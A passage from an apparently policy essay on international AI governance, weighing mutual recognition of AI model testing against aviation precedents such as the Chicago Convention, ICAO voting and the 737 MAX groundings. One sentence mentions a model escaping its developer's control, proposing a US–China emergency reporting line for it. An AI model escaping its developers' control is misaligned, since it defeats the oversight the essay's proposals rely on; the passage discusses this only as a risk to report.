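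Recognition would mostly save American companies work in Europe, since Washington has no licensing requirement that it could waive for a European developer. That might interest the White House, which is concerned about those companies' costs. European officials would have to worry about access, since Washington has already used export controls to restrict two models. An agreement that didn't guarantee access for EU testers would be worth little to them.

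The United States and China already rely on the Chicago Convention's minimum. China's civil aviation law accepts foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences that meet it. Their rivalry hasn't prevented this, partly because an airworthiness certificate reveals little that a competitor could use. A Chinese team watching a full evaluation in an American laboratory would look like espionage to Washington, and Beijing would presumably feel the same about American visitors. Belfield gives fear of espionage as one reason an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a global one.

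The United States and China could still publish their test methods and compare results on models that both can download. Many Chinese developers release their weights, so American testers can examine those models without having to trust Chinese officials, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models. An emergency line for reporting stolen weights, or a model that had escaped its developer's control, would help both countries without requiring either to approve of the other's laws.

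Military use makes it hard to decide what a common minimum should cover. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Officials can usually distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones, but the same AI model can serve an army and the public. Exempting every developer with a military contract might exempt most of the important ones. But neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to sign a minimum that covered purely military models. The best available option is probably to cover any model that a developer also offers to civilians, even though this leaves out some very dangerous systems.

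### Would the minimum bring back the deadlock?

A and B turned to recognition because they couldn't agree on a rulebook. A common minimum is a small rulebook, so they might spend years arguing over what it should include. Each would have a reason to push for what its own regulator already does, because the other would then have to make most of the changes.

A short list should still be easier to agree on than a long one, particularly if it covers only dangers that both governments fear. International aviation standards also don't need unanimity. ICAO's council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and a state that objects can declare a difference instead of blocking it. The Soviet Union didn't join until 1970, so the system ran for more than twenty years without one of the two superpowers.

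Opting out works less well for a list of five or six AI requirements than it does in aviation, where an authority can reject a rule on runway markings and remain a good partner. If A rejected the rule that gives B access to unreleased models, B would lose much of the protection it wanted. The objection therefore seems right about the United States and China, which disagree about what a minimum would need to include. It is much weaker for the EU and Britain, which could begin with a test for one danger.

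### States too powerful to exclude

The EU's aviation list gives some support to the complaint that only weak states suffer for poor supervision. Russia is the one major power on it, and the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines over the invasion of Ukraine before it listed them in April 2022, so the safety ban had little further effect. In a survey the European Commission published with the June update, 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to keep politics and economics out of the list, but the EU has never had to test that trust by banning every airline from the United States.

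It would be at least as reluctant to ban every American AI model. Withholding chips wouldn't work either, because American companies design most of the advanced ones. Making them depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but those countries' governments rely on the United States for security and would be unlikely to cut off American developers.

Regulators are more willing to block a single product than to reject another country's whole regime. China and the EU both grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, but kept accepting other American aircraft. This is a good reason to let B block one model without passing judgment on A's whole regime. Other states may then follow. Trager and colleagues point out that when one country stops flights for safety reasons, as Britain did with Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian airliner crashed in 2015, others may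 review their own position. If ten states froze new models from A in the same week, A's developer would lose access to far more than B's market.

But regulators grounded the MAX only after two crashes, and the EU and China could do without one type of aircraft for a while. If A's newest model were far better than any alternative, B's companies would press their government to let it in, and the freeze might not last. A common minimum would therefore bind middle-sized states more tightly than the United States or China. B could still gain from a treaty with a powerful A that entitled it to incident reports and early access to models, since it has no right to either now.
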